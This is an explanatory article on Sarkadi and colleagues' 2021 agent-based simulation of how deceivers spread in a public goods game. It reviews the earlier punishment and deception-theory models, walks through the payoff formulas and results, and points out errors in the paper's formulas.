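# "The Evolution of Deception": the 2021 Simulation by Sarkadi and Colleagues

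## Before 2021: models of punishment and theories of deception

*The evolution of deception* is a simulation study of when deceivers spread through a society whose members share knowledge, and which kinds of policing restore cooperation. Ştefan Sarkadi, Alex Rutherford, Peter McBurney, Simon Parsons and Iyad Rahwan published it in *Royal Society Open Science* in September 2021. They asked whether deception breaks down cooperation even in societies that have institutions for punishing free-riders, and whether a society with deceivers in it can reach cooperation at all. They simulated populations of 100 agents, simple programs that each follow one strategy until they switch to another. Knowledge is a public good in the simulation, so everyone can draw on it, including those who have added nothing true to it.

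The paper joins two earlier lines of work. Two of its authors, Rutherford and Rahwan, had co-written a 2014 model of corruption, and the 2021 game descends from that line. The other three, Sarkadi, McBurney and Parsons, had co-written a 2019 paper with Rafael Bordini that modeled one deceiver reasoning about one target.

### The public goods game

In a public goods game, each player chooses whether to pay a fixed amount into a common pool. The pool is then multiplied by a fixed number and shared equally among all the players, whether they paid or not. Sarkadi and colleagues used five players, a contribution of 1 and a multiplier of 3. If all five pay, the pool of 5 becomes 15 and each player gets 3 back, a gain of 2. If one of them keeps the money, the pool of 4 becomes 12 and everyone receives 2.4, so the four contributors each gain 1.4 and the free-rider gains 2.4.

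A contribution of 1 becomes 3, of which the giver gets back a fifth, or 0.6, and so loses 0.4 whatever the others do. A self-interested player therefore keeps the money. If all five do this, they gain nothing, but each would have gained 2 if all had contributed.

Evolutionary versions of the game drop the reasoning. Agents play, compare earnings and copy. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons*, set out the version on which the 2021 authors built. Their procedure picks two agents at random, i and j, with average payoffs P_i and P_j. Agent i then adopts j's strategy with probability

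1 / (1 + exp[−s(P_j − P_i)])

where s is the imitation strength. At s = 0 the choice is a coin toss. At s = 10, an agent who sees another earning 0.1 more copies it about 73% of the time. At s = 1000, the lower of the two settings in the 2021 paper, the same formula makes copying all but certain even for an advantage of 0.01. As s goes to infinity, agents always copy whoever earns more and never copy whoever earns less.

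If agents only imitated each other, they would eventually all share one strategy and have nothing else to copy. The model therefore adds exploration. With a small probability μ, an agent switches to a random strategy, regardless of anybody's earnings. Such a switch can represent a mistake or a deliberate experiment. The quantity of interest is each strategy's long-run share, averaged over many rounds of copying and exploring.

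### Peer-punishers, pool-punishers and loners

Sigmund and colleagues asked how costly punishment could emerge and persist among selfish agents. Their model has five strategies. Cooperators pay into a common pool but don't punish. Defectors play without paying. Loners stay out of the game for a small fixed payoff. Peer-punishers pay in and then fine each defector in their group, bearing a cost for every fine. Pool-punishers pay in and also put a fixed sum into a punishment fund before the game begins, much like paying for a police force. The fund fines defectors in proportion to the number of pool-punishers in the group.

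Both kinds of punishment have the same weakness. Cooperators who don't punish are second-order free-riders, because they benefit from the order that punishers maintain without contributing to it. If these cooperators displace the punishers, defectors can return unpunished. One remedy is second-order punishment, or punishing those who fail to punish.

The model includes loners because they allow cooperation to recover after a collapse. In the main example, a loner earns 1, a member of a fully cooperative group earns 2, and defectors among themselves earn 0. (Sigmund and colleagues divide each contribution among the *other* players only, which leaves the payoff of full cooperation at 2.) When everyone defects, loners earn more, so they take over. A single contributor among loners has nobody to play with and also earns 1, so by chance a loner is as likely to copy the contributor as the contributor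 is to become a loner. Once there are two contributors, they can play together and earn 2 each, so others copy them. When everyone cooperates, defectors can spread again, and the cycle repeats. Without punishment, this cycle continues, and under strong imitation and rare exploration the population consists of contributors a quarter of the time, defectors a quarter of the time and loners half the time.

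Punishers can enter the population at the same point in the cycle as contributors. If the game is compulsory, that opportunity never arises, and defectors dominate the population permanently.

The outcome after punishers enter depends on their type. The table gives the long-run shares for a population of M = 100, calculated from Sigmund and colleagues' formulas for very strong imitation and very rare exploration.

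| Punishers available | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners | Pool-punishers | Peer-punishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool only, no second-order punishment | 28.6% | 28.6% | 28.6% | 14.3% | – |
| Peer only | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.9% | – | 94.4% |
| Both, no second-order punishment | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 94.7% |
| Both, with second-order punishment | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Pool-punishers do badly in the first row because they pay into the fund whether or not there is anyone to punish. A cooperator among them always earns more, so cooperators spread and defectors follow. Peer-punishers pay only when there is a defector to fine. When everybody contributes, they earn as much as cooperators, so a lone cooperator can take over only by drift, with probability 1/M in a population of size M. The peer-punishers' share in the third row, (3M+6)/(3M+23), therefore rises with population size.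 Peer-punishment still breaks down now and then, when cooperators drift in and defectors exploit them. Loners then replace the defectors, and eventually peer-punishers return.

Second-order punishment reverses the outcome. The fund can fine anyone who has not paid into it, including cooperators and peer-punishers. Pool-punishers declare themselves before the game, so non-payers are identifiable even when nobody defects. Peer-punishers cannot tell who else would punish when everyone contributes, because peer-punishers and cooperators then behave identically. But the stability of pool punishment requires payments to the fund, which lower earnings. With a payment of 0.7, a population of pool-punishers earns 1.3 per head, compared with 2 for a population of peer-punishers.

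Peer-punishers also succeed only if agents rarely experiment. With an imitation strength of 10 and no second-order punishment, Sigmund and colleagues found that an exploration rate of around 0.01 was enough to destroy cooperation and leave loners in the majority. Sarkadi and colleagues used a rate of 0.001. They also started from the version without second-order punishment, so their deceivers had to overturn near-total control by peer-punishers.

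### Free-riders who buy their way out

Sigmund and colleagues acknowledged that they had not addressed who guards the guardians. Abdallah, Sayed and colleagues (2014) took up this question in *Corruption drives the emergence of civil society* by adding a corruptor, an agent who contributes nothing to the pool and pays the central authority a fee to escape its fines. They kept second-order punishment, the condition under which pool-punishers had won outright.

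With severe central fines, pool-punishers no longer dominated. They made up about 35% of the population in the long run, with loners at 20%, corruptors at 19% and defectors at 11%. With mild central fines, peer-punishers reached 93% and cooperation largely recovered. Severe fines led to more free-riding than mild ones because the fund also fines peer-punishers for not paying into it. When those fines are severe, they drive out the only agents who punish corruptors despite bribes, leaving only the central authority that the corruptors have already bribed.

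Abdallah and colleagues also added a hybrid punisher, who pays into the fund and fines free-riders directly. Hybrid punishers came to make up 96% of the population even under severe central fines, despite bearing the costs of both roles. (The hybrids in the 2021 paper instead combine punishment with questioning suspected deceivers.) In the 2014 model bribery always works, but *Evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in a population with probabilistic corrupt enforcers* (2019) lets defectors offer bribes, and enforcers accept them, only some of the time. It also cites an experiment with human players in which the possibility of corruption significantly reduced provision of the public good.

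Sarkadi and colleagues cite the 2014 result as a parallel to their own, since decentralised policing does better in both, but the parallel is loose. Corruptors evade the central fund but remain visible to peer-punishers, who can therefore rescue cooperation. A deceiver evades both kinds of punisher by passing for a cooperator, so adding more of either cannot be expected to help.

### Two theories of human deception

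Sarkadi and colleagues drew on research into how people lie to one another to give their deceivers costs and risks. They took their measure of trust from the communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory. Levine explains in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* that people presume others are honest and usually do not consider that a speaker might be lying. He regards this as mostly a good thing, because communication could not work without it and most people are honest most of the time. However, it also means that a liar meets little resistance until something triggers suspicion. *The Brunswik Lens Model*, a paper on deception and autism, describes the process in terms of thresholds. A strong enough trigger makes the listener scrutinise the message, but the listener goes back to believing it unless the evidence of deceit passes a further threshold. The same paper reports that non-autistic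 adults judging whether someone is lying are right 54% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%.

In the 2021 model this becomes a level of trust that falls as open defectors multiply, and deceiving costs less where trust is high.

The 2021 model includes cognitive load, leakage and communication skill as terms in the deceiver's payoff. All three come from interpersonal deception theory, which the communication scholars David Buller and Judee Burgoon set out in 1996. The theory treats a lie as an interaction in which both parties watch and adjust to each other. *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* (Walczyk, Igou and colleagues, 2013) summarises the theory as saying that a liar has to invent a plausible message, look honest while delivering it and monitor how the listener is taking it. The mental effort this takes is the liar's cognitive load. When the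 load is too great, the liar fails to monitor some of their own behaviour and gives away clues, such as vague details, long pauses and a tendency to pull away from the listener. This is called leakage. More skilled communicators cope better with the load.

The assumption that deception takes extra mental effort has fairly good support as an average, but less as a rule for every deceiver. Burgoon (2015), in *When is Deceptive Message Production More Effortful than Truth-Telling?*, reviewed brain-imaging studies in which lying drew more heavily on memory and self-control than truth-telling did, but also listed thirteen factors that can shrink or reverse the difference. For example, a false one-word reply to a spouse's question about the day takes no more effort than a true one. Telling a dying patient the truth can be harder than offering false hope. Honesty may also take more effort when a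 self-serving lie is easy and there is little time to think.

The two theories also disagree about leakage. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, doubts that observable behaviour such as an averted gaze or a speech error helps much in judging whether a particular statement is true, and advises interviewers to ignore it and check what was said against known facts. A model that takes trust from one theory and leakage from the other therefore draws on both sides of an unresolved dispute. The problem is limited because Sarkadi and colleagues define leakage loosely, as a track of evidence that might lead an interrogator to the deceiver. This definition covers false claims that somebody can look up as well as nervous pauses.

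### The 2019 model, where deceivers do reason

*Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) includes an agent who thinks about what another agent believes, which neither the punishment models nor the payoff terms do. The deceiver, Donald, has a theory of mind, the ability to represent what an interrogator called Ivan believes and to work out what Ivan would conclude from each possible answer. Donald deceives by trying to make Ivan believe something that Donald thinks is false, in pursuit of some further goal.

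Suppose Donald wants Ivan to think the north road is passable, and Ivan believes that if the bridge is standing, the road is passable. (The paper uses logical symbols; the bridge is only an illustration.) Donald knows the bridge is down. When Ivan asks about it, Donald simulates both answers and finds that only the lie would lead Ivan to the conclusion Donald wants. Donald then estimates the lie's chance of success by multiplying Ivan's trust (0.4 in the paper's worked example), Donald's communicative skill (0.8) and Donald's confidence in this model of Ivan's mind (0.8). The result is about 0.26. That is enough for a reckless Donald, who lies if the estimate is at least 0.25, but a cautious Donald requires 0.75 and so tells the truth.

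Ivan also has a threshold for believing an answer. A credulous Ivan believes it when trust is at least 0.25, and a sceptical Ivan only when trust is at least 0.75. With trust at 0.4, the sceptical Ivan rejects Donald's honest answer, concludes that the bridge is standing and infers that the road is passable. This is the false belief that Donald had wanted to plant but had decided not to risk planting. The authors call this unintended deception, and they observe that a deceiver can get the reward without lying when the listener is too sceptical.

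The result depends on the strong assumption that a distrustful Ivan adopts the opposite of the answer he is given, rather than merely setting it aside. If he suspended judgement, he would stay ignorant about the bridge, and the truthful answer would do no harm. Scepticism is not strictly necessary, since a credulous Ivan makes the same mistake once trust drops below 0.25, but the sceptical threshold widens the range of trust over which honest answers backfire. The broader warning fits truth-default theory well enough. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, a commentary written from that theory's standpoint, argues that trust serves people well where honesty predominates, and that suspicion helps where deception is pervasive or especially harmful.

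The 2021 model left out all of this reasoning. Its agents have no theory of mind, so a deceiver does not represent what anyone believes, simulate a listener's conclusions or weigh whether a particular lie would work. Deceivers are free-riders whom the ordinary punishers cannot detect. An agent copies the strategy because it earns a good payoff, or adopts it by chance through exploration, and the mental effort of deceiving appears only as a sum subtracted from the payoff. The 2019 paper counted an interaction as deceptive only if the deceiver had a model of the target's mind, so by its standard the "deceivers" of 2021 would not qualify.

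## The 2021 model: strategies, costs and payoffs

### Knowledge as the common pool

Sarkadi and colleagues interpret the common pool as a society's shared knowledge, and contributing to it as sharing truthful information. A defector uses what others have shared and adds nothing. A deceiver adds false information, such as fake news or forged data, and passes it off as a real contribution. A loner would neither use the pool nor add to it.

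Sarkadi and colleagues worry about a "tragedy of the digital commons", an idea from the philosophers Gian Maria Greco and Luciano Floridi, in which people exploit and pollute shared information. The model's payoffs represent the exploitation but not the pollution. A false contribution counts as zero, the same as a defector's silence, so lying does no more damage than contributing nothing. In an encyclopedia, a false entry is usually worse than a missing one. Payouts also fall for everyone as the proportion of free-riders rises, which suits a pot of money better than an encyclopedia, where people who read without contributing take nothing away from the others. Apart from its labels, the model contains nothing specific to knowledge.

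### Nine strategies in six games

The model has nine strategies, and each of the six games offers agents a different selection.

| Strategy | What the agent does | PGG1 | PGG2 | PGG3 | PGG4 | PGG5 | PGG6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Contributes and pays a tax for enforcement | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Defector | Openly contributes nothing | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Loner | Stays out for a fixed payoff | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
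| Pool-punisher | Contributes and pays into a fund that fines defectors | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – |
| Peer-punisher | Contributes and fines defectors one by one | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | – |
| Deceiver | Contributes nothing but passes for a cooperator | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Interrogator | Contributes, questions apparent cooperators and fines deceivers | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | – |
| Pool-hybrid | Interrogates and pool-punishes | – | – | – | – | ✓ | – |
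| Peer-hybrid | Interrogates and peer-punishes | – | – | – | – | – | ✓ |

PGG1 is the baseline without deception, and PGG2 adds deceivers whom nobody can catch. In PGG3 and PGG4, interrogators replace one kind of punisher, so separate agents pursue deceivers and defectors. In PGG5 and PGG6, a single hybrid agent does both jobs. Sarkadi and colleagues interpret the pool-hybrid as a centralised institution and the peer-hybrid as a decentralised one. Both hybrids question suspects case by case after the game and differ only in how they punish defectors, so the contrast is narrower than those labels suggest.

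No game includes both peer-hybrids and ordinary peer-punishers, so Sarkadi and colleagues tested whether peer-hybrids can hold off free-riders, but not whether they can hold off punishers who leave the questioning to them. A peer-punisher added to PGG6 would benefit from the hybrids' work without bearing the cost of questioning people, and with an equal share of the tax would earn at least as much as they do.

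### The payout from the pool

Every agent who takes part receives

payout = c × r × (N − n_FR − n_L − 1) / (N − n_L − 1)

where c is the contribution (1), r the multiplier (3), N the population (100), n_FR the number of free-riders of both kinds and n_L the number of loners. (Sigmund and colleagues use M for the population and N for the group; the 2021 paper swaps the letters.) The payout is three times the share of contributors among the other participants. It is an average over all the groups of five into which an agent might fall, rather than the result of one particular game.

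The paper's text differs slightly from the formula and describes an equal split, as Abdallah and colleagues also do. Under an equal split, contributors get back part of their own money, so contributing costs them 0.4 instead of the full 1 it costs under the formula, which returns none of it. When everybody contributes, each player gains 2 under either rule.

The formula contains a mistake. The "−1" in the numerator removes the player from the count of contributors, which is correct for a contributor. Free-riders aren't in that count, so for them it removes someone else's contribution. Sigmund and colleagues use separate formulas for the two cases and omit this "−1" for defectors. The 2021 version lowers each free-rider's payoff by 3/(N − n_L − 1), which is 0.03 when there are no loners and 0.33 when there are 90. In a population of only defectors, each would earn −0.03 from an empty pool.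 Since the mistake lowers free-riders' earnings, it probably doesn't explain why deceivers do well.

Sometimes an agent who is willing to play has no one to play with. The chance that all four other members of the group are loners is

P_σ = C(n_L, M − 1) / C(N − 1, M − 1)

where M is the group size (5) and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b agents from a. In that case the agent gets σ, the loner's payoff. Sarkadi and colleagues set σ at 0.3 to encourage participation, whereas both earlier models used 1. The lower value also makes free-riding more attractive relative to staying out. An unpunished free-rider now does better than a loner once about a tenth of the other participants contribute, where a σ of 1 would require a third.

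### Fines, taxes and rewards

The table gives the rest of each agent's payoff. The middle column applies only if a game takes place, so the model multiplies its value by (1 − P_σ) and then adds P_σ × σ. The model multiplies the last column by (M − 1)/(N − 1), or 4/99, the chance that any given other agent is in the same group. With 25 defectors in the population, for example, an agent with a different strategy meets about one defector per game. The number of enforcers, n_E, is the total number of punishers, interrogators or hybrids present.

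| Strategy | From the game | Further costs and rewards (× 4/99) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | payout − c | − β |
| Defector | payout | − (B × n_PoP + b × n_PeP) |
| Pool-punisher | payout − c − G | + β × n_C / n_E |
| Peer-punisher | payout − c | + β × n_C / n_E − c_b × n_D |
| Deceiver | payout | − (cognitive load + leakage) |
| Interrogator | payout − c | + β × n_C / n_E − c_Int |
| Pool-hybrid | payout − c − G | + β × n_C / n_E − (c_Int + G) |
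| Peer-hybrid | payout − c | + β × n_C / n_E − (c_Int + c_b × n_D) |

Here n_C, n_D, n_PoP and n_PeP are the numbers of cooperators, defectors, pool-punishers and peer-punishers. Each punisher in the group fines a defector 0.7 (B or b). In PGG5 and PGG6, the defector's fine is calculated from the number of hybrids instead of punishers. A peer-punisher pays 0.7 for each fine it imposes (c_b), and a pool-punisher pays 0.7 per game (G).

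The tax, β, replaces second-order punishment. Its nominal value is 0.5, but after scaling by 4/99 a cooperator loses only 0.02. Even this small loss matters when agents reliably copy whoever earns more. A lone cooperator among 99 peer-punishers earns 1.98 while they earn 2.00, so they almost never copy it. In the 2010 model the two would tie, and cooperators could spread by chance. Enforcers also share the tax revenue, so a rare enforcer can receive a large amount. One peer-punisher among 99 cooperators collects 2 in tax and earns 4 altogether.

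The tax also affects how cooperation can return to a population of loners. A single cooperator in that population has no one to play with but still owes the tax, so it earns 0.28, less than the loners' 0.3. A single peer-punisher owes no tax and earns the same 0.3 as the loners. By these formulas, cooperation can return only through agents who enforce it.

The table gives a corrected reward for the pool-punisher. The paper's formula is β(n_C/n_PoP) + n_PeP, which leaves the number of peer-punishers outside the division. Under that formula, a lone pool-punisher among 99 peer-punishers would collect 4 and earn 5.3 against their 2. Peer-punishers could not then have held almost all of PGG1, as they did, so the program must have used a different rule, presumably the division among all enforcers that the paper's prose describes. The pool-hybrid's formula subtracts G twice, but the second subtraction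 is only 0.03. The publisher's PDF has the same formulas as the web version, so these are not conversion errors. The program may not contain the other errors either.

### What deceiving and interrogating cost

Trust is the share of the population that is not openly defecting:

t = (N − n_D) / N

The deceiver's cognitive load is then

cognitive load = (n_C + n_Int + n_Dec + n_P) × (1 − t) × (1 − skill)

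The first bracket adds up cooperators, interrogators, deceivers and punishers, all the agents a deceiver has to fool. It includes other deceivers because they too look like cooperators. Communicative skill is 0.5 in the main runs.

If there are interrogators, the deceiver also pays for leakage:

leakage = n_Int × γ × Γ

where γ, the risk of getting caught, is 1 − skill, and Γ is the fine for deception (0.8). Each interrogator in the group therefore costs a deceiver 0.4 on average. Despite its name, this term is an expected fine. Interpersonal deception theory treats leakage as a result of mental strain, but in the formula it depends on neither cognitive load nor trust. A deceiver under heavy strain is no easier to catch than one under none.

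The interrogator's costs are

c_Int = γ × c_Γ × n_Dec + c_interr × (n_C + n_Dec)

An interrogator incurs a cost of 0.5 (c_interr) for each agent it questions and, if the questioning succeeds, another 0.5 (c_Γ) for punishing a deceiver. It therefore loses 0.5 on a cooperator and an average of 0.75 on a deceiver. Because interrogators also question honest cooperators, they incur the questioning cost even when there are no deceivers.

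Interrogators split the tax, but each bears the full cost of questioning. One interrogator among 99 cooperators pays 2 for questioning and collects 2 in tax, which leaves it marginally ahead of the cooperators. Two interrogators among 98 cooperators each pay 1.98 and collect 0.99, so they earn about 1 each while the cooperators earn 1.98.

### One deceiver among 99 peer-punishers

Consider a population of 99 peer-punishers and one free-rider, with no loners. The payout is 3 × 98/99, or about 2.97.

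If the free-rider is a defector, the expected fine is 99 × 0.7 × 4/99 = 2.8, which leaves a payoff of about 0.17. The punishers earn far more, so the defector soon copies one of them.

If the free-rider is a deceiver, the punishers impose no fine. The cognitive load is zero because there are no open defectors (t = 1), and leakage is zero because there are no interrogators. The deceiver keeps the whole 2.97, while each punisher earns 1.97 after contributing, so other agents will copy the deceiver.

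When nobody openly defects, the cost of deception is zero even for the least skilled deceiver, because the formula multiplies (1 − skill) by zero. Punishers who drive out defectors therefore lower the cost of deception.

The cognitive load of deception is greatest when half the population openly defects. With 50 defectors, 49 peer-punishers and one deceiver, it reduces the deceiver's payoff by 0.51. The deceiver still earns 0.95, compared with 0.07 for a defector and −0.96 for a peer-punisher. With more defectors, the load falls because there are fewer agents left to deceive.

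A deceiver with no skill would bear a load of at most 1.01, while an honest cooperator in the same population loses 1.02 to contribution and tax. The parameters therefore guarantee that, where nobody interrogates, a deceiver at any level of skill earns more than an honest cooperator.

### Running the simulation

Each run began with 100 defectors and lasted 100,000 games, and each game started with the population left by the previous one. Sarkadi and colleagues ran each of the six games 1,000 times at an imitation strength of 1000 and 1,000 times at infinity, for 12,000 runs in all. They averaged each strategy's share over the 1,000 runs in each condition. The exploration rate was 0.001 throughout. In separate tests, they varied some of the deception parameters, including skill, the tax and the fine for deception.

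"The Evolution of Deception" calls the lower setting "weak/intermediate" social learning, which is misleading, since agents at s = 1000 almost always copy anyone who earns even 0.005 more. The two settings differ noticeably only when agents' earnings are within a few thousandths of each other. Modelling a society in which people pay little attention to one another's success would require a much lower value of s.

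### Trust, skill and memory

The model counts deceivers towards trust, which makes sense while they pass for cooperators and give nobody reason for suspicion. It makes less sense once interrogators catch them, because in truth-default theory evidence of deceit ends the presumption of honesty. In the model, exposing deceivers leaves trust unchanged, and a population of 100 deceivers would have perfect trust. Loners also count towards trust, although they contribute nothing and may have left because the pool was worthless.

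All deceivers in a run also have the same level of skill, and an agent who copies the strategy acquires that level at once. Agents don't improve with practice or give up deceiving because they lack talent. Sarkadi and colleagues cite evidence that a few people tell most of the lies in face-to-face interactions, and suggest calibrating the model against such data. Because skill doesn't vary within a run, the model cannot show whether a few highly skilled deceivers could persist where average ones fail.

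Agents also have no memory of one another. A deceiver incurs an average penalty for the risk of getting caught and enters the next game with no record of past deception. Sigmund and colleagues had already left out reputation and repeated interactions to keep their model minimal. The omission matters more for deception, since exposure normally makes a liar harder to believe next time. It also weakens the comparison Sarkadi and colleagues draw between peer-hybrids and users of Silk Road, an online drug market whose members could look up a seller's past dealings in public forums and earned rewards for exposing bad ones. That system relied on reputation, which the simulated agents don't have.

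The model leaves out reputation, which probably makes deception easier than it would be among agents who remember each other's past behaviour. Leaving out reasoning could favour either side. A deceiver who could reason might contribute when interrogators were present and deceive otherwise, while an interrogator who could reason would not need to question everyone.

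## What the six simulations found, and why

Sarkadi and colleagues counted cooperation as established when all contributors together, including enforcers, made up a larger average share of the population than free-riders. The table gives both shares as percentages, and loners make up the rest.

| Game | Enforcers available | Contributors, s = 1000 | Free-riders, s = 1000 | Contributors, s → ∞ | Free-riders, s → ∞ |
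|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGG1 (no deceivers) | Peer- and pool-punishers | 99.8 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| PGG2 | Peer- and pool-punishers | 19.3 | 61.8 | 19.5 | 61.8 |
| PGG3 | Pool-punishers, interrogators | 18.7 | 59.2 | 18.7 | 59.4 |
| PGG4 | Peer-punishers, interrogators | 20.2 | 60.1 | 20.3 | 59.9 |
| PGG5 | Pool-hybrids | 13.9 | 60.1 | 13.4 | 60.2 |
| PGG6 | Peer-hybrids | 27.8 | 49.3 | 77.0 | 15.9 |

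Deceivers cut the contributors' share from nearly everyone to about a fifth. Only peer-hybrids reversed this, and only at infinite imitation strength.

Sarkadi and colleagues set out two hypotheses for each game, one per imitation strength. They expected cooperation in PGG1, its collapse in PGG2 and its recovery in the other four games. The predictions for PGG1 and PGG2 held. Seven of the eight predicted recoveries failed, including the one for PGG6 at strength 1000. The researchers reported these failures and chose some of the later games in response. For example, after pool-punishers did badly in PGG3, they tried peer-punishers in PGG4.

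The next table gives the results by strategy, in per cent. Every row except the last uses strength 1000, because the results of those games hardly differ between the two settings.

| Game | Cooperators | Defectors | Deceivers | Loners | Enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGG1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | – | 0.1 | Peer-punishers 99.8, pool-punishers 0.0 |
| PGG2 | 3.2 | 32.4 | 29.5 | 18.7 | Peer-punishers 13.3, pool-punishers 2.6 |
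| PGG3 | 8.3 | 37.8 | 21.5 | 22.0 | Pool-punishers 7.5, interrogators 2.9 |
| PGG4 | 3.5 | 34.3 | 25.8 | 19.6 | Peer-punishers 11.8, interrogators 5.0 |
| PGG5 | 8.5 | 34.4 | 25.8 | 25.9 | Pool-hybrids 5.5 |
| PGG6 | 9.5 | 29.5 | 19.9 | 22.8 | Peer-hybrids 18.4 |
| PGG6, s → ∞ | 2.8 | 9.6 | 6.3 | 7.0 | Peer-hybrids 74.2 |

PGG1 was meant to reproduce the 2010 result, and peer-punishers did win. They won by more than in the original, where the formulas give them 94.7% of a population of 100. The small tax on cooperators probably explains the difference, since it stops cooperators from drifting in among the punishers.

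### Why deceivers also bring back defectors

Sigmund and colleagues explained their results by asking, for each strategy, which others could invade a population that used only that strategy. Sarkadi and colleagues do not do this analysis, but applying it to the payoffs in their 2021 paper explains most of what happened in the later games.

In PGG2, a deceiver among peer-punishers earns about 1 more than they do, so deceivers take over. By then nobody is contributing, so the pool is empty. A lone defector among 99 deceivers earns slightly more than they do (−0.03 against −0.05), because it bears no cognitive load and no punishers remain to fine it. A loner earns more than either, at 0.3. Loners therefore spread, peer-punishers become established among them, and deceivers invade again.

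This is why defectors made up a third of the agents in PGG2, although peer-punishers had nearly eliminated them in PGG1. The punishers can still deter defectors, but the deceivers remove the punishers. The percentages in the table are averages over this turnover, so they do not mean that defectors held steady at a third of the population.

The analysis predicts the direction of change better than the exact shares. Under the 2010 imitation rule, even a strategy with a clear advantage needs about a thousand updates to take over a population of 100. At an exploration rate of 0.001, an agent also experiments about once every thousand updates, so a third strategy will often start spreading before the second has taken over.

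### Why separate enforcers fail

Interrogators can hold off deceivers. A deceiver among 99 interrogators earns 1.37, while each interrogator earns 1.94. But interrogators don't fine defectors, so a defector among them keeps the full 2.97. Peer-punishers can hold off defectors but not deceivers.

By the printed payoffs, no mixture of interrogators and peer-punishers can stop both kinds of free-rider in PGG4. It takes 64 interrogators to make a lone deceiver earn less than every enforcer and 37 peer-punishers to do the same to a lone defector, a total of 101 enforcers in a population of 100. Slightly harsher fines would reduce the total enough to fit, but nothing would keep the mixture in the right proportions. When there are no free-riders or cooperators, interrogators and peer-punishers earn the same, so their numbers drift until one group is too small to do its job.

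Another problem in PGG3 is that pool-punishers contribute 0.7 per game to their fund. In a population of enforcers, they earn 1.3 while interrogators earn 2, so they tend to disappear and leave the interrogators open to defectors. The results fit this explanation. Deceivers fell from 29.5% in PGG2 to 21.5% in PGG3, while defectors rose from 32.4% to 37.8%.

Sarkadi and colleagues write that peer-punishers in PGG4 hurt the performance of both interrogators and cooperators. Their figures support this only for cooperators, who had 3.5% in PGG4 compared with 8.3% in PGG3. Interrogators did better alongside peer-punishers (5.0%) than alongside pool-punishers (2.9%).

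### Why pool-hybrids fail

A pool-hybrid does both jobs, which removes the problem of proportions, but it still has to pay for the fund. A cooperator among 99 pool-hybrids earns 1.98 while each hybrid earns 1.25, because the cooperator pays only about 0.02 in tax and each hybrid pays 0.7 for the fund. Cooperators therefore replace the hybrids, and both kinds of free-rider then exploit the cooperators.

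Deceivers can also invade pool-hybrids directly. The expected fine reduces a lone deceiver's earnings to 1.37, but pool-hybrids earn only 1.21 because of their own costs. Earnings of 1.37 would be too low for a deceiver to invade peer-hybrids.

### PGG6 and a difference of 0.0002

A population of peer-hybrids can resist both kinds of free-rider, but cooperators remain a threat. A lone defector among 99 peer-hybrids earns 0.17 and a lone deceiver earns 1.37, while the hybrids earn about 1.94 in either case.

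With one cooperator among 99 peer-hybrids, the cooperator earns 1.9798 and each hybrid earns 1.9800. The payoffs are nearly equal because the cooperator pays a tax, each hybrid pays to question the cooperator, and the tax and the cost of questioning one agent are both set at 0.5. Each hybrid comes out 0.0002 ahead because it receives a share of the tax revenue.

With two cooperators, each hybrid has twice as many agents to question and earns 1.9600. The cooperators still earn 1.9798, so from this point on they have a clear advantage.

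The outcome therefore depends on whether a hybrid copies the first cooperator. At infinite imitation strength, agents always act on the difference of 0.0002, so no hybrid copies the cooperator, and the cooperator eventually copies a hybrid. At strength 1000, the formula from Sigmund and colleagues gives a hybrid that compares itself with the cooperator a 0.45 probability of switching. A lone cooperator thus has about a 45% chance of starting a takeover.

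Cooperators then spread until only one or two hybrids remain. Policing stops working long before that. A deceiver earns more than a cooperator when there are fewer than 64 hybrids, and a defector does too when there are fewer than 37.

Infinite strength does not make the hybrids completely safe. A lone cooperator survives for about 100 updates on average, and exploration produces a second cooperator in that time in roughly one case in forty. This may be why peer-hybrids averaged 74% rather than close to 100%, with a large standard deviation of 28 percentage points between runs.

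This explanation is an inference from the printed formulas and the 2010 imitation rule, but two reported results support it. First, PGG6 is the only game in which the two imitation strengths gave clearly different outcomes, and the only one in which the survival of cooperation depends on so small a gap. Second, Sarkadi and colleagues found that raising the tax helped peer-hybrids in PGG6. The formulas predict this, since a tax of 0.6 would put the first cooperator 0.0043 behind the hybrids and cut its chance of starting a takeover at strength 1000 from 45% to about 1%.

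The same formulas do not predict the PGG5 result, however. They give a lone cooperator among loners 0.28 and a lone pool-hybrid 0.27, both less than the loners' 0.3. Neither could easily spread, so loners should have filled most of PGG5, yet they averaged only 26%. The program probably leaves out at least one of the small charges that put these earnings below 0.3. The PGG6 explanation would still hold if the program omits those charges only when no game takes place, but it depends on a difference in the fourth decimal place and needs checking against the code. Raising the cost of questioning from 0.5 to 0.6 would test it directly. Cooperators should then invade peer-hybrids even at infinite strength, and the paper's one successful recovery should disappear.

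If the calculation above is right, infinite imitation strength helps because it eliminates honest agents who don't police. Sarkadi and colleagues instead take the effect to mean that agents in the real world need to learn quickly how to identify and punish sources of deception. But imitation strength doesn't affect how quickly agents learn to catch deceivers, since the hybrids question and fine in exactly the same way at both settings.

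### Tests of skill, tax and fines

Sarkadi and colleagues varied three parameters to see how far the results depended on them.

As communicative skill approached 1, deception prevailed in both PGG2 and PGG6. In PGG6, this is because a deceiver with perfect skill has no chance of getting caught. By the printed payoffs, however, a deceiver among 99 peer-hybrids already earns more than they do once its skill exceeds about 0.68, not far above the 0.5 used in the main runs. Sarkadi and colleagues suggest that artificial agents working as editors or investigators might match the skill of deceptive ones and so keep the deceivers' skill below 1. On these figures, a deceiver with skill just below 1 would still earn more than the peer-hybrids.

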